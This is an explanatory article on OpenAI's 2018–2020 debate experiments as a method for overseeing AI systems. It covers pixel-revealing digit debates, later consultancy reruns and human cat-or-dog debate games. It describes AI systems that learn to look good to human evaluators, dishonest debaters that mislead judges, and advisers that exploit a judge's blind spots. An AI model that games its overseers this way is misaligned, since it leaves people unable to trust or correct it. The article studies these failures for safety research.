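# OpenAI's early debate experiments with image classifiers and human debaters, 2018–2020

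## The debate game and what the experiments were meant to test

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue over the answer, a judge who knows less than they do picks a winner, and training rewards that system. The method succeeds if honest argument wins often enough that training produces honest systems. Researchers at OpenAI published the idea in May 2018. Over the next two and a half years they tested it, first with programs arguing over handwritten digits and then with people arguing over hidden photographs and physics problems.

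### Where human approval runs out

A common way to train an AI system is to have people say which of its behaviours they prefer, so that it learns to do more of what they like. This works as long as people recognise good behaviour when they see it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how well people can do this. The easiest are tasks a person can demonstrate, such as picking up a block. Next are tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate, such as a backflip in the body of an oddly built simulated robot. In harder tasks, the answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the examples of a program working in a computer-security environment and one that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

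If people reward a system for what looks good to them, it learns to look good. In *Writeup*, their account of OpenAI's later experiments with people, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist an incentive to be lazy and wrong. They also mention an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked like the right one in the flat video clip the human evaluators saw.

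One remedy is to have a second system point out flaws in the first one's answer. But an alleged flaw may be hard to judge too, or may not be a flaw, so the first system should get to reply, and the second to reply to that. In a debate, the two systems continue this exchange until a person can decide which is right.

### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
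2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The debaters would normally be two copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, much as the best Go programs did. The debate is needed only for training, and afterwards the model can answer without debating. To save human time, another model can learn to predict the judges' verdicts and replace them most of the time.

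Beth Barnes, one of the main researchers on OpenAI's experiments with people, said in an interview with Filan (2021) that a single transcript gives little reason to believe the winner, because the loser may have missed the best criticism. The hope for debate rests on how repeated training changes the model.

The paper's running example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns, thinking that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. It does not end just because the judge feels certain. After Bob's opening, the judge may have thought Bali was obviously right, having forgotten about the passport. After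 Alice's reply, the judge may have thought the same of Alaska, not knowing that a passport could be expedited.

The debaters in this example do not list the beaches, temperatures and flight times. They also cannot change their answers. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this is an unnatural way for people to talk, but they are interested in the end of training, when both debaters already open with their best argument.

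### Why one line of argument might be enough

The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical matter that may hold for some judges and questions and fail for others. If it holds, they hope that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone). They also hope that ordinary training would get close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

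A short debate can give a judge evidence about a complicated question without showing the full case for an answer. That case is a tree, with the answer at the top, the reasons for it below, then the objections to those reasons, the replies, and so on down to facts that a person can check. The whole tree may be far too large to show anyone, but a debate follows only one path down it. In the interview with Filan, Barnes describes one debater who has the tree in its head and another who walks down it looking for a leaf (an end point of the tree) with a flaw. If a capable opponent goes to the weakest leaf it knows of and the judge finds nothing wrong there, the judge has some reason to trust the leaves that the debate didn't reach. Go works in a similar way. The right first move depends on every possible continuation, yet a beginner who watches two strong players finish one game and counts the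 score has evidence about which of them opened better.

A sound leaf is evidence about the rest of the tree only if the opponent would have gone to a bad leaf had there been one, so the opponent has to know where the bad leaves are.

Debate also requires that one exposed flaw be enough to defeat the whole argument. In competitive debating, by contrast, a speaker loses credit for leaving any of the other side's points unanswered. Irving and colleagues see two ways their rule could fail. A judge who has heard one moving point and one misleading one may go on believing the moving one. Some good arguments also combine many weak pieces of evidence, so refuting a single piece proves little. For the second case, they suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point and letting opponents attack only overconfidence. They leave the question of whether people can judge such debates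 to experiment.

### P, NP and PSPACE

The theoretical support for the central claim is an analogy from complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take far longer. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both P and NP, and most computer scientists believe that it is much larger, though nobody has proved it.

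Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H, which reads a yes-or-no question q and the debaters' statements, then outputs a verdict. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. Which questions H can judge correctly depends on how many statements it reads before the verdict.

| Statements before the verdict | The answer is yes when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) accepts | P |
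| One, by Alice | for some x, H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | for some x, H(q, x, y) accepts whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | for some x₀, whatever x₁ is, for some x₂, and so on, H accepts | PSPACE |

In the third row, Alice needs a statement that holds up against every reply Bob could make. Each further exchange adds another "for some" or "whatever", and a textbook result shows that polynomial-length formulas that alternate in this way can express exactly the problems in PSPACE. This leads almost directly to the paper's theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect play by both debaters gives the right answer.

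Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must split her claim, so she says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second count. Alice splits it into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again disputes the second. She then says there is one in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob disputes the last pair, and Alice says that 14 is not prime but 15 is. The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 times 5, and Bob wins. The judge only had to do some addition and test one number. For numbers of n binary digits, there are 2ⁿ candidates to test, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps, but the debate needs only about n rounds.

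Bob, though, had to know at every round which half held the error, and for large numbers no practical computer could produce the counts he would need. The theorem allows for this by placing no limit on the debaters' computing power, only on the judge's. Irving and colleagues say that the result is an analogy and that they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude from it that the judge need not limit what the system can do. In *Debate update*, their follow-up to the experiments with people, Barnes and Christiano later called the hope based on this result too optimistic, because real debaters cannot always find the error.

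### What the experiments put in place of superhuman AI

Debate is meant for systems that think better than their judges, but few such systems were available to test in 2018. The experiments therefore gave the debaters information that the judge lacked and limited how much of it they could share. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In the digit experiment, the judge saw only a handful of pixels from an image that the debaters could see in full. In the later physics debates, the debaters understood the problem and the judge mostly did not.

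For this to work, some of what the debaters reveal has to be impossible to fake. Two people can argue forever about a coin toss that the judge never sees. Using hidden images also makes the honest debater's job easier in one respect. A debater can usually find the detail in a photograph that exposes a lie, but may not find the error in a long chain of reasoning even with every line in view. Hidden images therefore test whether a judge can use well-chosen evidence, and are a weaker test of whether a debater can find it. Physics problems come closer to testing the debater's ability.

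The experimenters also assigned one debater to be honest and the other, whom the 2018 paper calls the "liar", to be dishonest. The intended game has no such rule. Both debaters may argue for the same answer, which Irving and colleagues consider an advantage because neither is then rewarded simply for fooling the judge. But people tend to tell the truth out of habit, in ways that a trained system might not, so a debate between two honest volunteers would not test whether lying can win. If the honest debater beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play well would end up honest.

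It is hard for an experiment to show that honest debaters can beat every possible dishonest strategy. If they keep beating human liars, the liars may simply have been unskilled. A dishonest strategy that wins reliably is stronger evidence that the rules fail, because if a person can find it, a capable machine presumably can too. When Filan asked Barnes how one could trust a set of rules that people had failed to break, she said she did not expect experiments to give strong assurance. She hoped for principled arguments that the rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategy.

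### People in place of machines

Programs of the time could debate by revealing pixels of an image, but not in ordinary language. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed running debate experiments without waiting for programs that could argue in words. They argued that if the uncertainty is about human judges, people can play the debaters too, making the test a social science experiment with no machine learning. The idea comes from "Wizard of Oz" studies in human-computer interaction, in which a hidden person plays the machine, though here everyone knows the debaters are people. The experiment would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. The debaters need training before anyone measures the judges, because results from randomly chosen debaters would not show whether practised ones could learn to lie successfully.

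Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. It could help a biased judge reach better conclusions than they would alone if they are willing to adjust when someone points out the bias, but a judge who enjoys hearing their prejudices confirmed would reward debaters for confirming them and reach worse conclusions. They suspect that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, and they do not claim to know whether people meet it. Selecting and training judges might help. Philip Tetlock's forecasting research had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, and there might similarly be "superjudges".

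Good test questions are hard to find. The experimenters must know the right answer so they can score the result, but the judge must not know it, and the wrong answer has to sound plausible. The debate must be too short to contain a complete proof, or one side could write it out and ignore the other. The judge needs some facts to check, but should not be able to identify the liar from a nervous voice or a long pause, since a machine might give no such signs. Some of these requirements conflict. It is also difficult to use experts as debaters, because people who know a subject well enough to debate it have usually practised only telling the truth about it.

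The essay includes two informal trials on theoretical computer science. The first, on whether two complexity classes are probably equal, failed because the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater. The honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the second, on how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout, and each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. That judge and the others who later read the transcript all picked the honest side. Irving and Askell offer the transcript as an illustration and warn against treating it as data. They concluded from the trials that the structure of a debate matters a great deal. In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a short announcement of the essay, OpenAI said that it was starting this research and hiring social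 scientists to do it full time.

### Chronology

- May 2018: Irving and colleagues publish the debate game, the digit results and a website where people can argue over hidden photographs.
- February 2019: Irving and Askell call for experiments with human debaters.
- Late 2019: a team at OpenAI runs debates between people on physics problems and revises the rules as dishonest strategies succeed.
- February 2020: Barnes and colleagues publish their account of that work, including a new rule that lets debaters cross-examine each other.
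- December 2020: Barnes and Christiano report that a dishonest debater can often build a long false argument whose error neither side can locate, and that they have no fix for it.

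## Two programs debate a handwritten digit

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of white handwritten digits on black, long used by researchers to test image-recognition programs. A program given the whole picture names the digit correctly about 99% of the time. For the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues made the task hard by showing the judge only four or six pixels. Two debaters saw the full picture and chose which pixels to reveal, with each pixel standing in for a statement in a human argument.

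### The judge and the rules

The judge was a small convolutional network, a kind of neural network that detects local patterns in images. Irving and colleagues took its design from a programming tutorial and changed only the input, which consisted of two grids the size of the picture. The first grid had a 1 for each revealed pixel and a 0 everywhere else. The second had the brightness of each revealed pixel, with zeros for the hidden ones.

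OpenAI's researchers trained one judge to name digits from six pixels and another from four, chosen at random from those that were not black. The six-pixel judge trained on 30,000 batches of 128 pictures and the four-pixel judge on 50,000. Given random pixels from new pictures, the six-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

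After that, the judge stayed fixed. Training it further during the debates would have required the experimenters to supply the right answers, and debate is meant to work without them.

At the start of a game, the honest debater declares the true digit and the dishonest debater declares any other. They then take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, until the judge has four or six in total. The judge network gives each of the ten digits a score, called a logit, and the debater whose digit has the higher logit wins, even if a third digit scores higher than both.

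In the example from Irving and colleagues' blog post, the picture shows a 5 and Alice, the dishonest debater, claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which could belong to either digit. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink, and the judge picks 5. Every pixel Alice reveals is real, so she can mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show. Irving and colleagues argue that this favours honesty, because a picture is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than ones that convincingly show a lie.

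### How the program chose pixels

An untrained search program chose the debaters' pixels using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations of a game and records which opening moves lead to good results. Each continuation, or rollout, ended with a set of revealed pixels, which the judge scored. The program ran 10,000 rollouts before every move and then played the pixel it had tried most often.

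During the search, the program has to divide its rollouts between pixels that have done well and pixels it has hardly tried. For this, Irving and colleagues used PUCT, a selection rule from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Their paper prints this formula:

U(s, a) = c · P · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the position (the pixels revealed so far), a is a possible next pixel, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried that pixel from that position. The sum runs over all the available pixels b. The constant c is 1. In AlphaGo Zero, P is a neural network's estimate of how promising a move is. Irving and colleagues had no trained network for this, so they set P to 1 divided by the number of nonzero pixels. U is large for pixels that the search has rarely tried.

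The printed formula has no term for the results of earlier rollouts through a pixel. Used alone, it would spread the rollouts evenly over all the pixels, and the most-tried pixel would be no better than any other. The AlphaGo Zero rule picks the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier rollouts through that move. The digit search almost certainly used the full rule, but the paper shows only U(s, a), the term that encourages exploration.

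A dishonest debater can choose the lie that is easiest to defend, so the program played nine games on each picture, one for each false digit, and counted the picture as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies won. But the search is partly random, so over nine games the liar might win one only because the honest side's search went badly. Irving and colleagues reduced this effect by playing each game three times with different random seeds and averaging the results for each lie. This comes to 27 games per picture for each order of play, or about 1.6 million rollouts with six pixels.

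The search had full access to the judge and ran on the test images themselves. Irving and colleagues describe this as modelling debaters that make no errors of generalisation. The experiment therefore tests whether the honest debater wins when both sides play nearly as well as the game allows. It doesn't show whether trained debaters would learn to play that well.

### Win rates

Irving and colleagues also ran a version without precommitment, in which the dishonest debater names no digit. The judge picks the digit with the highest logit, and the dishonest debater wins if that digit is wrong. The table gives the share of games that the honest debater won in each version and, for comparison, the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

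| Pixels | First to move | Judge on random pixels | Honest wins, no precommitment | Honest wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Dishonest debater | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Mean of both orders | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Dishonest debater | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Mean of both orders | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

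With precommitment, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Averaging over three seeds made little difference. Without precommitment, the honest debater would have won 87.7% of the time with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

Without precommitment, the honest debater still did better than random pixels in every row, but the margin was under three percentage points when the debate used four pixels and the honest debater moved first.

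### Why precommitment and the last move matter

If the lying debater doesn't have to name a digit at the start, it can wait to see which pixels the honest debater reveals. Suppose the picture shows a 4. If the honest debater spends its first pixels on ruling out a 9, the liar can steer the judge towards a 7 instead. The honest debater then has to guard against all nine wrong answers with two or three pixels. If the liar has to commit to a 9 at the start, the honest debater can use every pixel to show the difference between a 4 and a 9. The same rule made Alice lose the holiday debate if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii. Irving and colleagues think this rule is why short debates can be powerful, because a claim fixed in advance leaves fewer arguments to cover.

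Precommitment helped more with four pixels than with six. With four pixels, it accounted for 25.5 of the 37 percentage points that debate gained over random pixels. With six, it accounted for 14.5 of the 29.5 points gained.

Moving second also helps, because the last player sees everything the opponent has done and the opponent cannot reply. Without precommitment, the honest debater gained 17.4 points from moving second with four pixels and 14.1 points with six. With precommitment, it gained about three points in either case.

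Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, gave a mathematical account of the advantage of moving second. They modelled the pixel game as a "feature debate", in which the world is a list of features, the debaters take turns revealing true values, and the judge updates its beliefs correctly on what it has seen. Suppose one debater wants the judge's final estimate to be high and the other wants it low. If the debater who wants it high moves first, the result is the maximum over its moves of the minimum over its opponent's replies. If it moves second, the result is the minimum over its opponent's moves of the maximum over its own replies. The first quantity is never greater than the second, so moving second can never hurt. The inequality does not determine how much moving second helps, and it may not help at all, since the two quantities can be equal.

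Kovařík and four others measured the advantage of moving second in 2019 at the AI Safety Camp, a programme for small-team research projects. They rebuilt the digit game and varied the number of rollouts. Moving second gave weak debaters a very large advantage, but most of it disappeared as the search grew stronger. They suspected that the second player benefits mainly because it has fewer moves to look ahead, which makes its search easier. If so, part of the gap in OpenAI's results comes from imperfect search. The evidence is thin, though, because the team could test only 100 pictures at the two highest search strengths.

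Kovařík and Carey also show that such debates reach the truth in the feature model if the answer depends on at most N features and each debater has N turns, since either side can then reveal everything that matters without help. With fewer turns, the outcome can be far from the truth. For example, a judge deciding whether a picture has an odd number of bright pixels may still have no idea after seeing all but one of the pixels. Naming a digit is much easier, because a few well-placed pixels reveal most of its shape.

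### Which lies succeeded

When the six-pixel judge saw random pixels, its mistakes followed no obvious pattern. In debates with precommitment, the lying program won mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

In both cases the false digit looks roughly like the true one with a gap closed. The natural way for the honest debater to refute the lie would be to show the judge a black pixel in the gap, where an 8 would be white, but the rules allowed only nonzero pixels. Irving and colleagues thought this was the likely cause of the failures. They did not report a run with black pixels allowed, so the explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, a designer could fix these failures by changing the rules.

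### What the gain in accuracy can show

The judge chooses among ten digits when unaided but between only two in a debate with precommitment, so the rise in its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% might seem to come partly from an easier question.

Choosing between two digits instead of ten helps the judge less than it seems to, because the honest debater has to win against all nine false digits. For any single set of pixels, the true digit beats the other nine only if it has the highest of the ten scores, which is also what the unaided judge needs to be right. The improvement comes from the honest debater being able to choose different pixels in each of the nine games to counter that game's false digit. The version without precommitment gives a better comparison because the judge chooses among ten digits both with and without a debate. In that version, the gain is 15 points with six pixels and 11.5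 with four.

A larger problem is that the experiment had no condition with a single adviser. The honest debater has access to the picture, the right answer and the judge's response to any selection of pixels. It chooses half of the pixels the judge sees, so it is no surprise that the judge does better with them than with random ones. An honest adviser that chose all of them would presumably help even more. A more useful comparison would be with a lone adviser that aims only for the judge's agreement, since training on human approval would produce that kind of adviser. Without these comparisons, the experiment cannot show whether having an opponent helps.

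Because the debaters cannot show false pixels, the experiment tests only whether lies of omission are harder to tell than to refute. OpenAI calls the experiments "quite preliminary" in its blog post.

A judge can also reach the correct verdict when no piece of the revealed evidence is informative by itself. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) shows this with an artificial data set. The judge, Arthur, receives one feature of a hidden item from the honest Merlin and one from the dishonest Morgana. Every feature belongs equally to both classes, so Arthur cannot infer the class from one feature alone. But if the two debaters show different features, the pair identifies the item, and if they show the same one, Arthur follows a fixed rule that Merlin took into account when choosing. Arthur therefore classifies every item correctly from features that are individually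 uninformative. This is a risk for methods that use debate to explain a program's decisions, such as the one in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025), in which two agents argue for different classes.

### Training a classifier on the verdicts

OpenAI's experiment did not use debate outcomes to train any program, as debate would if it were used as a training method. The AI Safety Camp team, after obtaining win rates close to OpenAI's, used the outcomes to train a classifier that saw whole digits but never the true labels. The classifier proposed a digit for a picture, and a debater defended the proposal against an opponent that had not committed to any alternative. If the proposal survived, the training program adjusted the classifier to make that answer more likely; otherwise, it left the classifier unchanged.

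Training was stable, and the classifier's accuracy ended up considerably higher than the honest debater's win rate in the debates that trained it. The team thought some of the judge's errors probably cancelled out. A judge who wrongly rejects the label 5 for some 5s may still accept it for most of them, which can be enough for a network to learn what a 5 looks like.

This showed that the training loop can run, but it is weak evidence for debate itself. To save computing time, the team limited the debaters to 100 rollouts a move, and acknowledged that this gave results similar to training on debates with randomly chosen pixels. The judge had also learned from labelled digits, so the labels still reached the classifier indirectly. The team also tested debate on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, and the honest debater won somewhat less often. Clothing fills more of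 the frame than a digit does, so the debaters had about ten times as many possible moves to search.

### A rerun with the missing comparisons

A more recent post on the forum LessWrong, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, reran the digit experiment with the conditions that OpenAI left out. It divided each picture into 36 cells and let the judge see four. There are 58,905 ways to choose the four cells, few enough for a program to work through every line of play exactly, without Monte Carlo search.

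Unlike in 2018, neither debater is assigned the honest role. The first debater commits to the digit it can best defend. The second has no digit of its own and reveals cells to lower the judge's score for the first debater's choice. The main measure is how often the first debater's digit is correct. In consultancy, a single adviser with no opponent picks the digit and the four cells that together get the highest score from the judge.

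The table gives results for a judge trained on random cells and then kept fixed, as in 2018. The last column uses a version of MNIST altered so that all the digits have the same average image and the same correlations between pixels, which makes simple shortcuts useless.

| Condition | What the figure measures | MNIST | Altered MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random cells | Judge's accuracy | 60.6% | 58.0% |
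| Adviser promoting the answer of a classifier that sees the full picture | Judge's accuracy | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Judge's scores averaged over all selections | Accuracy of the averaged answer | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Consultancy | Accuracy of the adviser's digit | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Debate, four turns | Accuracy of the first debater's digit | 95.3% | 93.3% |

The second row is close to the missing honest adviser, and it beats debate. But an honest adviser is hard to get, so this result is not an argument against debate. Debate beats an adviser who seeks only the judge's approval by about five points on MNIST and by 21 on the altered version. Across six data sets of digits, clothing and photographs, its lead ranges from 4.8 to 22.9 points. *my personal research agenda version 1*, which uses the same grid of 36 cells, likewise reports about 95% for debate and 90% for consultancy on ordinary MNIST.

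The third row complicates this result. Averaging the judge's scores over every possible selection, with no adviser or debater, does nearly as well as debate on MNIST and slightly better on the altered version. The average over thousands of selections is a much better guide than one random selection of four cells. The 2018 baseline used only one random selection, so any clever use of the judge looked impressive by comparison.

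The experimenters then varied the strength of the players with quantilizers, agents that choose at random among their best few options instead of always taking the best. A stronger consultant gave worse answers because it found rare selections that fooled the judge, while accuracy in debate stayed roughly level. The experimenters concluded that the opponent was mainly keeping the first player away from the judge's blind spots, and that the exchange itself gave the judge little information. Such protection could still be valuable where averaging is impossible. For example, random lines from a book seldom answer a question about it, whereas random pieces of a picture usually give some information about what it shows.

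Debate lost its lead when the experimenters trained the judge on the selections each method produced. On MNIST, a judge that could also see which digit the first player claimed was 94.4% accurate with consultancy and 94.1% accurate with the best version of debate. No version of debate clearly beat consultancy on any data set they tried.

The experimenters had good reason to train the judge. The theory behind debate assumes a judge limited only by its computing power, and a judge used to random cells does not account for an opponent having picked some of the cells it sees. But such training needs the right answers, which is why Irving and colleagues left their judge fixed. A human judge falls between a trained judge and a fixed one, open to some training but likely to keep some blind spots. The comparison may also put debate at a disadvantage, because an exact search was too slow with a changing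 judge. Each method instead examined 1,296 plays per picture, which covered 2.2% of the consultant's options and less than 0.4% of the debaters'.

The 2018 experiment assigned one debater to lie, so it could not test what happens when both argue for the same answer, as the intended game allows. In the rerun, the experimenters tried having the second debater also commit to a digit before revealing any cells, and based each side's reward on how far its digit outscored the other's. The debaters often named the same digit. Their scores then tied whatever they revealed, so neither had any reason to show useful cells. In the two-turn version, the first debater's digit was still right 93.8% of the time, but a judge who saw the cells without the claims was right only 58.4% of the time, no better than with random cells.

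*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* proposes letting the second debater name its digit only after all four cells are visible, so that neither side can count on a tie. The second debater thus regains some of the freedom that the liar lost in 2018 by having to commit to a digit in advance. The judge's accuracy rose to 87.8%, while the accuracy of the first debater's answers fell to 88.1%.

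## People debate whether a hidden photo shows a cat or a dog

The programs in the digit experiment could only reveal pixels. To try debates in which the debaters can also talk, Irving and colleagues built a website where people play the two debaters and the judge. The debaters see a photo of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. One debater argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one, and the judge decides whom to believe.

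### Talk, rectangles and one pixel

The players talk in the same room or over a separate text channel, and anything they say may be a lie. The debaters can draw rectangles on the photo. The judge sees them on a blank background, so a debater can point to a spot without showing what is there. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game, and these pixels are the only information the judge can be sure is true.

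According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Debate Game teaches you and your friends how to lie* (2018), players upload their own picture and flip a coin to decide who lies. Irving and colleagues also suggest a version in which each debater may reveal one word from a hidden Wikipedia page.

In the main example, the photo shows a cat. Alice, the honest debater, draws a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit it is an eye, so he says the animal is a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle.

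Bob now has to say what is at the top and bottom. If he says those parts are green, Alice can reveal a pixel there and prove him wrong. If he says they aren't, he has to explain why the blade of grass stops short in both directions, which will take another lie about another part of the photo. The exchange narrows the question about the animal until the two disagree about the colour of a particular pixel and Bob can't think of a plausible way out. Alice then reveals the pixel and wins.

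A debate can also end without anyone revealing a pixel. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives an example with a photo of a puppy in front of a brick wall. The honest debater, Red, marks a long, floppy ear. Blue marks a smaller part of the same ear, which by itself looks like the pointed ear of a cat. Red says that if Blue's part were the whole ear, part of the head would be next to it, where there is only brick. Blue says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red then marks the area where the edge of the bricks would have to cross the animal and says that it is all one colour, and Blue resigns.

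### How one pixel can check many claims

Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. If Bob knows this is false, he can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he in effect admits that she told the truth. Alice can then describe more pixels, and Bob can expose any false description the same way. Irving and colleagues therefore don't consider the one-pixel limit a serious restriction. They think the only real limits are the length of the debate and whether the judge can follow it.

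This works only if the judge treats one proven lie as decisive and the claim is one that a pixel can disprove. For example, a single pixel of a different colour disproves "This whole rectangle is one colour." When people played the game, most of the difficulties came from claims that a pixel can't disprove, such as "This looks like fur."

### How often honesty won

OpenAI staff played the game informally. Irving and colleagues report that lying is extremely difficult once the players know what they are doing, and that the honest debater usually wins. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also reports that honesty won most of the time. Askell said in a 2018 talk in London that the debates had been "fairly good" at giving judges accurate beliefs. None of these accounts gives the number of games or a win rate, and OpenAI reported no formal trial.

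People find it hard to lie quickly, which is one reason for caution about the honest debater's wins. Irving and Askell point out that a judge can ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the photo as possible. The honest debater just describes the photo, while the liar has to invent details that fit together. A machine might not have this difficulty, so an honest win of this kind would be weak evidence about debates between machines. In their blog post, Irving and colleagues say they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. The honest side still tended to win, which is mildly encouraging, but nobody measured how much of its advantage came from the remaining difference in speed. Irving and Askell were wary of running a full experiment until someone with more social science experience had helped design it.

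The game meets several of Irving and colleagues' requirements for a good test, and photos are plentiful, but the task is unrealistic and has no obvious connection to human prejudice. They acknowledge that someone could accept debate for cats and dogs and still doubt that it would work for complex moral questions, where the judge may begin with a mistaken conviction. They suggest choosing questions on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then checking whether the bias changes as debates go from one step to two or three.

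### One player's account

The most detailed description of the game comes from a player who wrote about several games within a week of the website's launch. Shah (2018) reported in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, a digest of AI safety research, that the player had become more optimistic about debate but worried that it worked only because the examples were so simple.

The player knew a lot about cats and dogs and thought this gave him a significant edge. In one game, he argued honestly that the photo showed a tortoiseshell cat. He marked the differently coloured patches of its coat and said that dogs never have this colouring. The judge had to take his word for it. A liar could have made up a similar rule just as confidently, and the judge could not have disproved it by looking at any pixel.

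In another game he was the judge, and the debaters agreed on the colour of the animal's coat. He knew that only dogs have coats of that colour, so he could tell that the photo showed a dog. The debater arguing for a cat had presumably agreed to the colour without knowing that it ruled out a cat.

He found that asking both debaters to mark the eyes and nose often settled the debate, because cats and dogs have such different faces. Once the honest debater had placed these features, the liar usually struggled. But with one photo of a black cat, he thought a liar could point to a spot on its chest, call it the nose and describe a chocolate Labrador.

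Whiskers are good evidence for a cat, but he saw no way to prove with one pixel that they were there. A whisker is a thin diagonal line, which is awkward to draw with rectangles, and a single light pixel could also be white fur or light reflecting off dark fur. The only feature he found reliably useful was the shape of the pupil. The debater arguing for a cat draws a tall, narrow box around it, and the one arguing for a dog draws a square. They must then disagree about whether the pixels inside only one of the boxes belong to the pupil, and revealing one of those pixels can show who is right. This test fails when a cat's pupils are round, as they are in dim light.

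His group also noticed that the honest debater could respond faster. An honest debater can immediately point out the eyes, ears and paws, while a liar has to consider whether each lie will be easy to expose and whether each true statement will reveal the real animal. One strategy was to imagine a complete fake photo before starting and describe that, but the planning time wasn't quite long enough. The player wondered whether software could help by finding the most similar real photo of the other animal. With that help, human liars might be a better substitute for machines that can lie fluently.

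In one game, reported secondhand, the picture was a drawing of an ambiguous animal. One debater sincerely thought it was a cat and the other a dog. Each believed they had been assigned to lie, so both argued against their own opinion. The drawing had large round pupils, like a dog's, and a pink triangular nose, like a cat's. The fur looked more like a dog's, though it might just have been wet. The debaters could have agreed on the colour of every pixel and still disagreed about the animal. Even if both had argued for what they believed, they would have disagreed without either of them lying.

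### Agreed facts, disputed inferences

The player's main objection to the game was that revealing a pixel can settle a fact without settling what the fact implies. In the black cat example, if one debater says a spot on the cat's chest is dark and the other says it is light, revealing the pixel ends the dispute. But if both say it is dark, and one calls it fur while the other calls it a nose, revealing the pixel doesn't resolve their disagreement. They would first have to agree on what a dark pixel there would mean, and the liar has no reason to agree to anything that would help the judge.

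A similar dispute came up in one of his games. One debater revealed a pixel and claimed it was part of a pupil. Its colour was about #404040, a dark grey with red, green and blue each at 64 out of 255, which is rather light for a pupil. The debater had told the truth about the pixel's colour but lied about what it was part of. The opponent then revealed a neighbouring pixel from the real pupil, which was about #080808, or nearly black. The contrast between the two players' pixels gave the judge a good reason to doubt the first debater.

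Small lies can also weaken the threat of exposure. If a liar calls a light grey pixel medium grey, revealing that pixel proves little, because a judge who sees one grey dot has nothing to compare it with. The honest debater may also hold off on revealing a pixel in case a bigger lie comes later. In the worst case, the liar could describe an adversarial example, a version of the photo with many pixels slightly altered so that a classifier mistakes the cat for a dog. No single pixel would differ enough from the real photo to expose the lie.

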